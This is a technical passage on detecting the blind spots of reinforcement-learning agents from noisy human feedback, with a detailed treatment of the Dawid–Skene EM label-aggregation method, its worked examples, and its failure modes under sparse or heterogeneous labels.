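Demonstrators also make mistakes, but these do not always make blind-spot detection worse. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2020) let their simulated demonstrator play imperfectly, the detector became better at separating safe observations from blind spots because the labels varied more. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues had already studied a harder case in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (2019), where the helper is reliably wrong in certain situations. They call the helper "the human", but it was also a program.

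This study changes the original problem by using an agent that perceives many features but has learned to ignore those that made no difference in its simulator. The driving agent, for instance, has features for ambulances but never encountered one in training. The human has practised only on roads without trucks. The aim is to predict where each will fail and give control to the other.

The method first finds which features the human uses. It trains logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict the human's actions from demonstrations. It then removes features one at a time if the predictions are just as accurate without them. The remaining features that the agent had ignored are the missing features.

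For each demonstrated state, the program predicts the human's action and compares it with the agent's. If they match, the agent gets a safe label. If they differ and at least one missing feature is active in that state, the agent gets a blind-spot label. If they differ and no missing feature is active, the program treats the mismatch as human error, so the agent gets a safe label and the human gets the blind-spot label. Using the predicted action filters out many of the human's slips, because an occasional wrong move hardly changes the prediction.

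The researchers also use the agent's simulator to label the human's blind spots, assuming that the agent is optimal there. A state counts as a human blind spot if the human's predicted action is much worse than the agent's. After an adjustment for how common each kind of blind spot is, one classifier estimates the probability that the agent will fail, and another estimates the probability that the human will. The agent acts unless its estimated probability of failure is higher than the human's.

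In this version of Catcher, fruits differ in colour and size. The agent trained on red and blue fruits of a single size, so it learned to ignore size. The human trained only on blue fruits, both large and small. As a result, large blue fruits are blind spots for the agent, and small red ones are blind spots for the human. Twenty texture features differ between the simulator and the real world but don't affect the right action. In the driving game, the agent changes lanes on a three-lane highway to avoid other vehicles. The agent's blind spots are states with ambulances nearby, and the human's are states with trucks nearby. Twenty features describing trees are irrelevant.

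In both games, sharing control in this way earned almost as much reward as a hand-off policy trained directly in the real world, and far more than either partner earned alone. Feature selection was essential. Without it, the program treated the real world's red trees as a sign of danger because the simulator's trees were green, so it always gave the human control.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues then made the human in the driving game commit more and more random errors. Their method's reward fell less than that of the alternatives, because it chose the agent wherever it found no sign of an agent blind spot. It even came to outperform the hand-off policy used as the ideal, which had been trained with a human who made no random errors. But the test suited the rule, because the errors were random, as the rule assumes, whereas the people in *Q-OIL* intervened in patterns.

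### When the rule excuses the agent

The rule attributes to the human any mismatch that it cannot connect to an ignored feature, so it misses the agent's errors whenever the relevant feature is absent. This is always the case in the original blind-spot problem, because the agent has no feature for emergency vehicles. Most large white vehicles in the demonstrations are ordinary cars, so the program predicts that the human would also drive on and finds no mismatch. The 2019 paper gives the example of an unreliable feature that detects 30% of ambulances, which would let the agent hand over control in those cases. The rule would still miss the agent's error in about 70 of 100 encounters with ambulances.

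Selection can also discard a feature that the agent needs. Suppose the agent already uses vehicle size, and the human demonstrates on roads where the only large vehicles are ambulances. Size then explains every time the human pulled over, so the program discards the ambulance feature as redundant. The human and the agent still act differently near ambulances, but the program finds no missing feature active there and attributes the difference to the human. The driving experiment avoided this problem by giving each type of vehicle its own set of features.

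An agent can also fail without ignoring any features. If the simulator had the wrong value for friction, for example, the agent may brake too late on a wet road. When a human brakes earlier, the rule classifies the mismatch as human error. If the agent and the human share a blind spot, their actions match and both appear safe. The 2019 study assumes that shared blind spots do not occur.

Excusing the agent with a false 0 lowers the agent's estimated risk, and the accompanying label against the human raises the human's. Control is therefore more likely to go to the agent in a situation it handles badly.

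A less drastic approach is to weigh random error against missing features as competing explanations. Ramakrishnan and colleagues did this in 2021 for their colour-blind agent, which acted at random 10% of the time. With 100 examples, their program assigned 70% probability to the correct answer, that colour was the only feature the agent could not see. Its estimate of the random error rate was much worse, with 40% as the most likely value. The program also had access to the true state and the best action throughout, which an agent looking for its own blind spots lacks.

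## Combining labels with the Dawid–Skene method

Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which comes from medical statistics, to turn each observation's list of labels into one estimated class. It needs no examples with known answers because it estimates the true classes and the noise in the labels together.

### Several doctors and no right answer

Dawid and Skene (1979) presented the algorithm in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were concerned with errors in patient records, where several clinicians record the same fact about a patient, their entries differ, and nobody knows the true answer. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the original data, in which five anaesthetists used a standard form to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point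 scale. One anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart, and the others rated each form once.

Dawid and Skene assumed that each patient belongs to one true class, and the prior is the share of patients in each class. They gave each observer a confusion matrix with one row per true class. The row for class 2, for example, holds the probabilities that the observer records a 1, 2, 3 or 4 for a patient whose true class is 2. They also assumed that the ratings are independent given the patient's true class.

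Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which these matrices overrule a majority. Category 1 covers 20% of items and category 2 covers 80%. Two annotators choose category 1 for an item, and a third chooses category 2. The first two are unreliable: they choose category 1 for 75% and 65% of the items that belong there, but also for 40% and 30% of the items that belong in category 2. The third chooses category 2 for 80% of the items that belong there and for only 10% of the others. The two explanations of the votes have these weights:

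category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The probability of category 1 is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 0.11, although it won the vote two to one.

### Expectation-maximisation

That calculation needs the prior and the matrices, which are unknown at the start. If we knew the true classes, we could compute both by counting the classes and each observer's errors, but the true classes are what the calculation is supposed to find. Expectation-maximisation (EM) therefore starts with a rough guess at the classes and alternates between two steps. The M step treats the current class probabilities as correct and computes the prior and the error rates from them. The E step uses these to recompute the class probabilities. The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

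Let *T*(*i*, *c*) be the current probability that item *i* belongs to class *c*, and let *N* be the number of items. Let *n*ᵣ(*i*, *l*) be the number of times observer *r* gave item *i* the label *l*, and *n*ᵣ(*i*) the total number of labels that observer gave it. Write θᵣ(*c*, *l*) for the entry in observer *r*'s matrix for true class *c* and label *l*. The M step is

*p*(*c*) = Σᵢ *T*(*i*, *c*) / *N*

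θᵣ(*c*, *l*) = Σᵢ *T*(*i*, *c*) × *n*ᵣ(*i*, *l*) / Σᵢ *T*(*i*, *c*) × *n*ᵣ(*i*)

and the E step is

*T*(*i*, *c*) ∝ *p*(*c*) × the product of θᵣ(*c*, *l*)^*n*ᵣ(*i*, *l*) over all observers and labels,

rescaled so that the probabilities for each item add up to 1. The M step is ordinary counting, except that an item with a 70% chance of belonging to a class counts as 0.7 of a member. The E step is Bayes' rule, as in the example with three annotators. Items may have different numbers of labels, because only the labels that an item actually received enter the product.

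Dawid and Skene described EM as a slow but sure way to reach the maximum-likelihood estimates, the values that make the recorded labels most probable. But Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) caution in *Learning From Crowds* that, although the likelihood rises with every iteration, EM may stop at a local maximum, where small changes lower the likelihood even though a better solution exists elsewhere. They suggest running it several times from different starting points.

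The method is still in use. *VGGSounder* (2025), an audio-visual test set, uses it to merge annotators' yes-or-no votes, and *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses it to combine labels from two language models. Both start the algorithm from trusted answers, which are items with five independent annotations each in *VGGSounder* and 400 human labels in the GitHub study. The blind-spot agent has no such list, but it gains one certain blind spot when an overseer reviews a mismatch and confirms that the action was unacceptable.

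### One confusion matrix for all labels

In the blind-spot version, agent observations replace patients, and the true classes are "safe" and "blind spot". The larger change is that Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimate a single confusion matrix for all the labels:

| True class | Label 0 | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 − *s* | *s* |
| Blind spot | 1 − *b* | *b* |

The method has three unknowns: the probability *s* of a 1 at a safe observation, the probability *b* of a 1 at a blind spot, and the prior α.

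The matrix describes how noisy the labels for a class are, not how reliable the person giving them is, because most of the 0s at a blind spot are correct judgements of harmless states.

Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, call a model with one shared matrix "pooled" and trace it to a 2004 paper by Albert and Dodd, so by their classification the blind-spot algorithm is not strictly Dawid–Skene. With a single overseer, the two models are the same because there is only one person's matrix to estimate. Pullin and colleagues likewise note that pooling is equivalent to assuming that one rater produced every rating.

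With several overseers, pooling would discard real differences between them. Liu and Wang (2012), in *TrueLabel + Confusions*, simulated three judges with very different error patterns. When data were plentiful, the pooled model recovered the true labels less accurately than models with a matrix for each judge, and it misestimated the share of each class even with 3,000 items. But separate matrices need a lot of data. Liu and Wang also used 6,008 ratings of search results from 148 real judges on a five-point scale. A model with a separate matrix for each of those judges has 2,964 free parameters, while a model with one shared matrix has 24. When they reduced the number of ratings per item, the model with separate matrices lost the most accuracy.

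Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose Dawid–Skene because it has few parameters, handles sparse data and has worked well across many problems. Liu and Wang's results suggest that the first two reasons hold because of pooling.

### A mixture of two binomials

When all overseers share one matrix, the order of the labels and who gave them don't matter. The model needs only the number of labels for each observation *i*, *n*ᵢ, and the number of those that are 1s, *k*ᵢ. Each label is 1 with probability *b* if the observation is a blind spot and *s* if it is safe. Because the agent doesn't know which type the observation is, *k*ᵢ follows a mixture of two binomial distributions.

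At least some observations need three or more labels. If every observation had two, the data would be the shares of observations labeled 1 zero times, once and twice. These shares add up to 1, so only two of them are independent, which is too few to determine three unknowns.

The update formulas follow from a short derivation. Let *w*ᵢ be the current probability that observation *i* is a blind spot. The expected log-likelihood, which the M step maximises, is

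Σᵢ *w*ᵢ [log α + *k*ᵢ log *b* + (*n*ᵢ − *k*ᵢ) log(1 − *b*)] + Σᵢ (1 − *w*ᵢ) [log(1 − α) + *k*ᵢ log *s* + (*n*ᵢ − *k*ᵢ) log(1 − *s*)].

Setting its derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*k*ᵢ / *b* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − *k*ᵢ) / (1 − *b*),

and solving for *b* gives the second of the formulas below. The same steps produce the formulas for α and *s*:

α = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ / *N*

*b* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*k*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*n*ᵢ

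*s* = Σᵢ (1 − *w*ᵢ)*k*ᵢ / Σᵢ (1 − *w*ᵢ)*n*ᵢ

The E step compares how well the two coins explain the labels. Write *B*ᵢ = α × *b*^*k*ᵢ × (1 − *b*)^(*n*ᵢ − *k*ᵢ) for the weight of the blind-spot explanation and *S*ᵢ = (1 − α) × *s*^*k*ᵢ × (1 − *s*)^(*n*ᵢ − *k*ᵢ) for the weight of the safe one. Then

*w*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ / (*B*ᵢ + *S*ᵢ).

### Two iterations by hand

Ramakrishnan and colleagues start the algorithm by setting each *w*ᵢ to the share of 1s among observation *i*'s labels. With five observations and ten labels each, this gives five starting values, each equal to the observation's number of 1s divided by ten.

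| Observation | Number of 1s | *w* at the start | *w* after one iteration | *w* after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| D | 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| E | 4 | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

In the first M step, the starting values add up to 0.6, so the prior is 0.6/5 = 0.12. The blind-spot row has 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.8 weighted 1s and 0.6 × 10 = 6 weighted labels, so *b* = 1.8/6 = 0.30. The remaining 4.2 of the six 1s belong to the safe row, which has 44 weighted labels, so *s* = 4.2/44, or about 0.095.

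The E step then recomputes each probability. For observation E, the blind-spot explanation has weight 0.12 × 0.30⁴ × 0.70⁶, or about 0.000114, and the safe explanation has weight 0.88 × 0.095⁴ × 0.905⁶, or about 0.000040. The probability that E is a blind spot is 0.000114/0.000154, or about 0.74. Fewer than half of E's labels are 1s, but a safe observation would probably have far fewer.

The second iteration starts from these values and separates the classes further. After several more iterations, the estimates settle near α = 0.22, *b* = 0.37 and *s* = 0.05, with E at 0.99 and C and D at 0.05. Five observations are far too few to make these rates reliable, but the arithmetic is the same for thousands.

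Starting from the averages also determines which class is named "blind spot". The formulas fit the labels equally well with the names "safe" and "blind spot" swapped, but observations with many 1s start with a high *w*, so the class with more 1s normally ends up as the blind spots.

### The running example with mismatch labels

In the running example, 50 of 1,000 observations are blind spots, each observation has ten labels, and the hazard is present on 20% of visits to a blind spot. Suppose the labels now come from demonstrations, and the agent and the overseer always choose different actions when the hazard is present. For simplicity, suppose also that action-mismatch noise affects 5% of harmless visits, at both safe observations and blind spots. Then 5% of the labels at safe observations are false 1s, and the share of 1s at blind spots is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24.

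With these rates, an observation with three 1s has the following weights:

blind spot: 0.05 × 0.24³ × 0.76⁷ ≈ 0.000101

safe: 0.95 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.000083

The probability of a blind spot is therefore about 0.55. The same calculation for other counts gives this table:

| 1s among ten labels | Expected blind spots | Expected safe observations | Probability of a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 568.8 | 0.006 |
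| 1 | 10.2 | 299.4 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 70.9 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| 5 or more | 3.3 | 0.1 | at least 0.98 |

The probability that an observation is a blind spot passes one half when three of its ten labels are 1s. Classifying every observation with at least three 1s as a blind spot finds about 22 of the 50 blind spots and wrongly includes about 11 safe observations, for a recall of 0.44 and a precision of 0.67. A majority vote requires six 1s, and the expected number of blind spots that reach six is 0.8. If ties also counted as blind spots, a majority vote would still find only about three.

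Changing one label from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of a blind spot by six, whatever the other labels are. Raykar and colleagues show that in the general model the log-odds are a weighted vote, with more weight for more reliable observers. In the pooled version every label has the same weight, so the method is still a vote, but it estimates the cutoff from the data instead of fixing it at one half.

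The cutoff also depends on the number of labels. With 50 labels per observation, or 50,000 in all, it falls from 30% to 16%, or eight 1s out of 50. Recall and precision both rise to about 0.94, while a majority vote finds almost nothing.

These figures assume that the algorithm has the correct rates. In practice it has to estimate them from the same labels, and a poor estimate can move the cutoff. With ten labels, a cutoff of two would raise recall to 0.73 and lower precision to 0.31. A cutoff of four would give a recall of 0.20 and a precision of 0.91.

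Standard software can make such errors more likely, because it often starts from the assumption that raters are mostly right. Pullin and colleagues' package, for example, adds the equivalent of eight imaginary ratings to each row of the matrix, 60% of them correct. This is sensible for anaesthetists, but at a blind spot a perfectly accurate overseer gives mostly 0s. In the running example, about 12.5 of a budget of 250 labels would fall on blind spots, and about three of those would be 1s. Even with the true classes supplied, the imaginary ratings would raise the package's estimate of *b* from 0.24 to about 0.38.

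A more basic problem is that the model gives every blind spot the same *b* and every safe observation the same *s*. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) criticise Dawid–Skene for ignoring differences between items and add terms for each item's difficulty. Blind spots differ in how often their hazard appears, and safe observations differ in how often harmless mismatches occur. These differences can make the method's estimates badly wrong.

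### When a single 1 is proof

If the overseer judges the agent's own action and never errs, safe observations never receive a 1. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore fix the safe row of the matrix at [1, 0], which means 100% acceptable labels and 0% unacceptable ones. The algorithm then estimates only α and *b*.

With *s* = 0, the safe explanation has zero weight as soon as one 1 appears, so *w*ᵢ = 1 for every observation with a 1. For an observation with *n* labels that are all 0,

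*w*ᵢ = α(1 − *b*)^*n* / [α(1 − *b*)^*n* + 1 − α].

In the running example with direct labels, we expect about 44.6 of the 50 blind spots to receive at least one label of 1. If the algorithm starts from the averages of these expected counts, the first M step gives a prior of 1%, which is far too low. The first E step corrects most of the error, because the observations with a 1 now count in full. The estimated number of blind spots is 45.0 after one iteration, 48.3 after two and 49.4 after three. It approaches 50 as the estimate of *b* approaches the true 20%.

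About five blind spots have no 1 among their labels. The algorithm spreads them evenly over some 955 observations and classifies all of these as safe, which gives a recall of 0.89 and a precision of 1. The mismatch example has the same hazard and number of labels, so its lower recall of 0.44 and precision of 0.67 are entirely due to the false 1s.

Pullin and colleagues complain that EM often produces estimates of exactly 0 or 1, which they consider implausible for real raters. When a program gives direct feedback, 0 is the right value for the safe row. But 0 would be wrong for people who sometimes interrupt without cause, so the unconstrained version would be safer for them.

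### Using the features as well as the counts

Dawid–Skene uses only the labels of each observation. In Catcher, three 1s on the left half of the screen count as much as three on the right, although the hazard exists only on the right. The classifier can learn this difference, but only after the aggregation step has assigned the classes.

Raykar and colleagues proposed estimating the true labels and training a classifier together. They replaced the constant prior with the classifier's prediction from the item's features, and retrained the classifier in every M step. They tested this on 2,115 regions of mammograms, using biopsy results as the truth and labels from simulated radiologists. One measure was the probability that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless region. For the final classifier, this was 0.905 with joint estimation and 0.884 when the researchers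 aggregated the labels first. For the estimated classes of the labelled regions, the figures were 0.972 and 0.921.

The blind-spot papers aggregate labels before training. A joint method might help, because the papers already assume that blind spots correlate with visible features. Suppose a program learned that all 50 blind spots in the mismatch example lie in one half of the observations. The prior in that half would be 10% and the cutoff would still be three, but the false alarms from the other half would disappear. Precision would rise from 0.67 to 0.81 with no loss of recall.

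### The comparison in Catcher

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared Dawid–Skene with two simpler ways of preparing the labels. Majority vote gives each observation its most common label. The all-labels method passes every label to the classifier as a separate training example. The rest of the training was the same in each case.

They used only mismatch labels because they expected aggregation to help most where simple techniques cannot remove the noise. They tested four settings, with labels from either random states or demonstrations and either a strict or a lenient simulated overseer. In each setting they varied the label budget, ran the full experiment 25 times and averaged the results. They measured F1 on labeled observations, weighted by how often the trained agent visits them, so the comparison covers noise removal but not predictions for new observations.

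| Source of mismatch labels | Strict overseer | Lenient overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Random states | Dawid–Skene far ahead of both alternatives | Dawid–Skene far ahead of both alternatives |
| Demonstrations | Dawid–Skene ahead of both alternatives | Dawid–Skene level with majority vote, far ahead of all labels |

Random states spread the labels evenly over the observations, and Dawid–Skene could recover the prior and the confusion matrix. Majority vote classified most observations as safe, as it would in the running example.

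The all-labels method failed for a different reason. Raykar and colleagues point out that using every label separately amounts to treating the share of 1s as the probability of the class. In the running example, an observation with three 1s in ten labels therefore gets a 30% probability of being a blind spot, while Dawid–Skene gives it 55%. The all-labels method also uses the overall share of 1s as the prior, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute its low scores to a poor estimate of the prior. This error varies with the noise: the true prior in the example is 5%, but the overall share of 1s is 1% with direct labels and 6% with mismatch labels. The 6% is close only because the false 1s happen to offset the 0s at blind spots.

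All three methods did worse with demonstrations, which missed some of the blind spots the agent would later meet. With the lenient overseer, many safe observations also had false 1s, and Dawid–Skene could not fully separate them from blind spots. It tied with majority vote, and both scored low. In a related test of the whole pipeline with Dawid–Skene, the F1 score on labelled observations was 0.21 for lenient demonstrations and 0.84 for random states with the same overseer. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report similar trends in Flappy Bird.

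The wins over majority vote on random states are convincing but limited. Majority vote is an unusually weak baseline here because most correct labels at a blind spot with a rare hazard are 0s. It does much better in ordinary annotation. With labels from trained judges, it came close to Liu and Wang's best model. In another of Raykar and colleagues' tests, four real radiologists assessed 75 breast lesions. The probability of ranking a cancer above a harmless lesion was 0.937 with majority vote and 0.944 with EM.

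A fairer baseline than majority vote would be a vote with a lower fixed cutoff, such as flagging every observation where at least 20% of the labels are 1. Comparing Dawid–Skene with this baseline would show how much of its gain comes from estimating the cutoff and how much from not requiring a majority. Neither blind-spot paper includes this comparison.

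## When label aggregation gives the wrong answer

The Dawid–Skene algorithm's estimates of the prior and the error rates can be badly wrong when labels are scarce or one of the model's assumptions is false. This is hard to notice because the algorithm still converges and still assigns most observations a probability close to 0 or 1.

### Too few labels per observation

Suppose each of the 1,000 observations in the running example receives one direct label, and 1% of the labels are 1s. That fits the truth, in which 5% of observations are blind spots and the hazard is present on 20% of visits to them. It would fit equally well if 50% of observations were blind spots and the hazard were present on 2% of visits to them, because both pairs of numbers multiply to 1%. Labelling more observations once each would not distinguish the two cases. Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable, meaning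 that different parameter values predict exactly the same data.

In general, identifying a mixture of *m* binomial distributions requires at least 2*m* − 1 labels per item. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022) credits this result to Teicher in 1963, and *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) cites a 1964 proof by Blischke that the condition is necessary and sufficient. For two classes, the minimum is three labels, the same number we got by counting the unknowns.

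With only two labels per observation, very different rates of blind spots can fit the same data. In the example with mismatch labels, 5% of observations are blind spots, and the share of 1s is 24% at blind spots and 5% at safe observations. The data would look the same if 20% of observations were blind spots and the shares were about 14% and 4%. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) describes the result as a ridge in the likelihood, a line of parameter values that fit almost equally well. The point where the algorithm stops on that line depends on its starting values.

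Direct feedback removes one unknown, because safe observations never receive a 1, so two labels are enough in principle. If *x*₁ is the share of observations with one 1 and *x*₂ the share with two, then

*b* = 2*x*₂ / (*x*₁ + 2*x*₂).

In the running example, we expect 16 observations with a single 1 and 2 observations with two 1s, which gives the correct *b* of 20%. But the expected count of 2 can easily come out as 0 or 4. If it is 4 and the other count stays at 16, the estimated number of blind spots falls from 50 to 36. If it is 0, which happens about 14% of the time, the best-fitting answer is that all 1,000 observations are blind spots, with a hazard on fewer than 1% of visits.

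Label aggregation can go wrong when the budget is small, because few observations receive more than one label. If 250 labels fall at random on 1,000 observations, only about 26 observations receive two or more, and about 2 receive three or more. Aggregation can also go wrong when there are too few 1s. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues had the simulated lenient overseer review its demonstrations in Catcher, the F1 score on labelled observations fell from 0.21 to 0.08, although the review had removed every false 1. They attribute the drop to a poor estimate of the prior, caused by the small number of 1s that remained.

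### Blind spots that rarely go wrong

The ecologists' method for estimating how many sites a species occupies uses the same model as direct feedback. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, set out its formulas. Let ψ be the share of occupied sites and *p* the chance of detecting the species on one visit to an occupied site. If surveyors detect it on the second and fourth of five visits, the probability of that record is ψ*p*²(1 − *p*)³. If they never detect it, the probability is

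ψ(1 − *p*)⁵ + (1 − ψ),

because the species may be present but missed, or absent. Replace sites with observations, ψ with α and *p* with *b*, and this is the constrained Dawid–Skene model. MacKenzie and colleagues also assumed that nobody ever detects a species that isn't there, which corresponds to fixing the safe row at [1, 0].

They applied the method to volunteers' records from 29 wetlands in Maryland. The volunteers had heard American toads at 34% of the sites, and the model estimated the true share at 49%. In simulations with 20 to 60 sites, the estimates were reasonably unbiased with five or more visits and a detection probability of at least 0.3. With two visits, the probability had to be at least 0.5. When detection was poor, the estimated share sometimes drifted to 1, as in the two-label example above. The standard error then became very small, which made these poor estimates look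 very precise. The running example has a detection probability of only 0.2, below the range where the method did well, though it has many more "sites".

Estimation is harder when the hazard is present more often at some blind spots than at others. Suppose it is present on 38% of visits to 25 of the blind spots and on 2% of visits to the other 25. The average is still 20%. With ten direct labels each, we expect at least one 1 at nearly all of the first group but at only about 5 of the second, for a total of 29. The constrained model assumes a single rate, and most of its evidence comes from the frequent hazards, so it estimates a rate of about 33%. At that rate, ten visits would produce at least one 1 at almost every blind spot. The model therefore estimates about 30 blind spots in all, which implies that the detector has missed fewer than one when it has missed about 21.

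The same thing happens in bird surveys. *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* (Rhinehart, Czarnecki et al., 2026) compares two landscapes. In one, birds occupy 50% of sites, and surveyors detect them on 80% of visits to each occupied site. In the other, birds occupy 80% of sites, but detection is close to certain at some and close to impossible at others. With two visits per site, the two landscapes produce nearly identical records, and the basic model estimates 52% occupancy for the second. With ten visits, the estimate rises only to 64%. In 9,000 simulations of moving, singing birds, noticing that detection varied took between 3 and 20 visits per site.

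Ecologists disagree about how much this matters. Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2013), in *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models*, found that the equations often have several solutions and that the estimates are unstable when data are sparse. They also argued that when detection depends on how many animals live at a site, the bias can be as large as if one had ignored missed detections. Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2014), in *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous*, replied that this holds only when sites differ extremely, as in the one scenario Welsh and colleagues had considered.

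Very rare hazards are the most worrying case for blind spots. An ambulance may be one in fifty large white vehicles, and another hazard may appear once in ten thousand encounters. The Catcher experiments don't test this, because the fruit is bad with the same probability everywhere on the right half of the screen. Labels from random states in Catcher come close to meeting the model's assumptions, which probably helped Dawid–Skene.

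A common remedy is the beta-binomial model, which lets each item have its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the class average. In Rhinehart and colleagues' simulations, it needed fewer visits than the basic model to reach negligible bias. But it needs more than the three labels per item that suffice for a plain mixture. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) studied a version with two classes and one extra parameter for the spread. They proved that it needs at least five labels per item, and that five are enough for almost all parameter values. Even a well-fitted beta-binomial model can only estimate how many rare hazards the labels missed. It can't identify which of the observations labeled all 0s are hazards.

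### A single false alarm

With the safe row fixed at [1, 0], even a few needless interruptions greatly reduce the detector's precision. Suppose an overseer objects to 1% of acceptable actions. The chance that a safe observation gets at least one false 1 among ten labels is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, so we expect the detector to flag 91 of the 950 safe observations. It also flags 45 of the 50 blind spots, so its precision is 45/136, or about 0.33.

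The false 1s also distort the estimated rates. There are now 136 observations with at least one 1, and most of them have exactly one. The algorithm fits this pattern with a low *b* of about 9% and an estimated 225 blind spots, more than four times the true number. Collecting more labels makes the problem worse, because every extra label at a safe observation is another chance of a false alarm.

Alternatively, the algorithm can estimate the safe row. If its estimated rates are correct, it requires at least two 1s among ten labels, or five among fifty.

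| Safe row | Labels per observation | Blind spots flagged | Safe observations flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at [1, 0] | 10 | 45 | 91 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Fixed at [1, 0] | 50 | 50 | 375 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Estimated | 10 | 32 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Estimated | 50 | 49 | fewer than 1 | over 0.99 | 0.99 |

Estimating the row reduces recall by a quarter with ten labels and by almost nothing with fifty. The fixed row reaches a precision of 0.9 with ten labels only if the overseer interrupts no more than about one acceptable action in 1,900. Few people are likely to be that careful for hours, so the fixed row is suitable for very little besides simulated overseers.

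Ecologists have changed their models in the same way. *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data* extends earlier work by Royle and Link to software that sometimes mistakes another sound for the target species. If *f* is the chance of a false detection, an occupied site produces a detection with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and an empty site does so with probability *f*. The table above uses the same formula, with *p* as the hazard's frequency.

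### Stuck estimates and swapped classes

Even when no rate is fixed at 0, ordinary EM can estimate one as 0. If the estimate of *s* ever reaches 0, EM treats every observation with a 1 as certainly a blind spot. The next M step then counts no 1s among the safe observations and sets *s* to 0 again, so *s* stays at 0 in every later iteration, even if many of the 1s are false.

Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, prevent this with a small change called projection. After each M step, they raise any estimate below a small number λ to λ and lower any estimate above 1 − λ to 1 − λ. They show that the change almost certainly makes no difference when no worker is close to always right or always wrong. It matters only at those extremes, which include direct feedback on blind spots.

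λ therefore needs to be chosen carefully. In an example where *b* is 20% and the prior is 5%, an observation with one 1 among ten direct labels is certain to be a blind spot if *s* is 0. The probability falls to 59% if *s* is 0.001, and to 13% if *s* is 0.01. A sensible λ would be no lower than the overseer's known false-alarm rate.

Gao and Zhou also proved that EM with projection reaches nearly the best possible error rate if it starts from a good initial guess, which avoids poor local maxima. Their proof covers a simpler model in which each worker is equally accurate in both classes. The projection step is easy to apply to blind-spot labels, but the guarantee doesn't cover them because their accuracy differs greatly between classes. In the mismatch example, 95% of the labels at safe observations match the true class, but only 24% of those at blind spots do.

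A poor starting point can also make the algorithm swap the two classes. Gao and Zhou check whether the workers' estimated average accuracy is above one half, and swap the classes back if it isn't. Zhang and Martinez require only that positive items receive more positive labels than negative items do. For blind spots this means *b* > *s*, which is easy to check after the algorithm stops. A stricter rule, that most labels in each class must be right, would exclude the correct answer.

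### A good fit to the wrong classes

Sometimes the algorithm finds two real groups of observations that don't match the division between blind spots and safe observations. In the earlier example, a lenient overseer steps away from distant bad fruit on 20% of visits to 100 safe observations. If the hazard is also present on 20% of visits to the 50 blind spots, and the other 850 observations receive only 0s, the best-fitting solution has *s* = 0, *b* = 20% and a prior of 15%. It puts all 150 observations with mixed labels in the blind-spot group, so precision is about one third. More labels and better starting points don't help, because this is the best fit.

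Adding a third class for safe observations with harmless mismatches works only if its share of 1s differs from the blind spots' share. Even then, with three classes, the 2*m* − 1 rule requires at least five labels per observation, and someone has to decide which of the two groups with 1s contains the blind spots. An easier solution is to have the overseer review a few mismatches from each group.

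Gao and Zhou give an example in which Dawid–Skene does worse than majority voting because its model is wrong. Half of the workers are right 80% of the time on common items and guess on rare ones, and the other half does the opposite. Dawid–Skene estimates each worker's ability mostly from the common items, so it gives too little weight to the workers who are good at rare ones. With 10,000 items, 100 of them rare, Gao and Zhou's lower bound implies that Dawid–Skene gets at least about 12 labels wrong with a probability of at least 30%, for any number of workers the theorem covers, while the error rate of majority voting falls exponentially as workers are added.

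They conclude that majority voting is more robust to a wrong model, but their example requires most labels for each item to match its true class, which isn't the case at a blind spot with a rare hazard. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which majority voting recovers a rare class as the number of labels grows. The condition requires a quantity to exceed 1, but in the running example it is only 0.4, so the condition isn't met. A vote with a lower cutoff might keep some of the robustness, but someone would have to choose the cutoff.

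### Several labels from one encounter

Dawid–Skene multiplies the probabilities of an observation's labels as if each label were independent evidence, but several labels that a car collects while behind the same white van are not independent.

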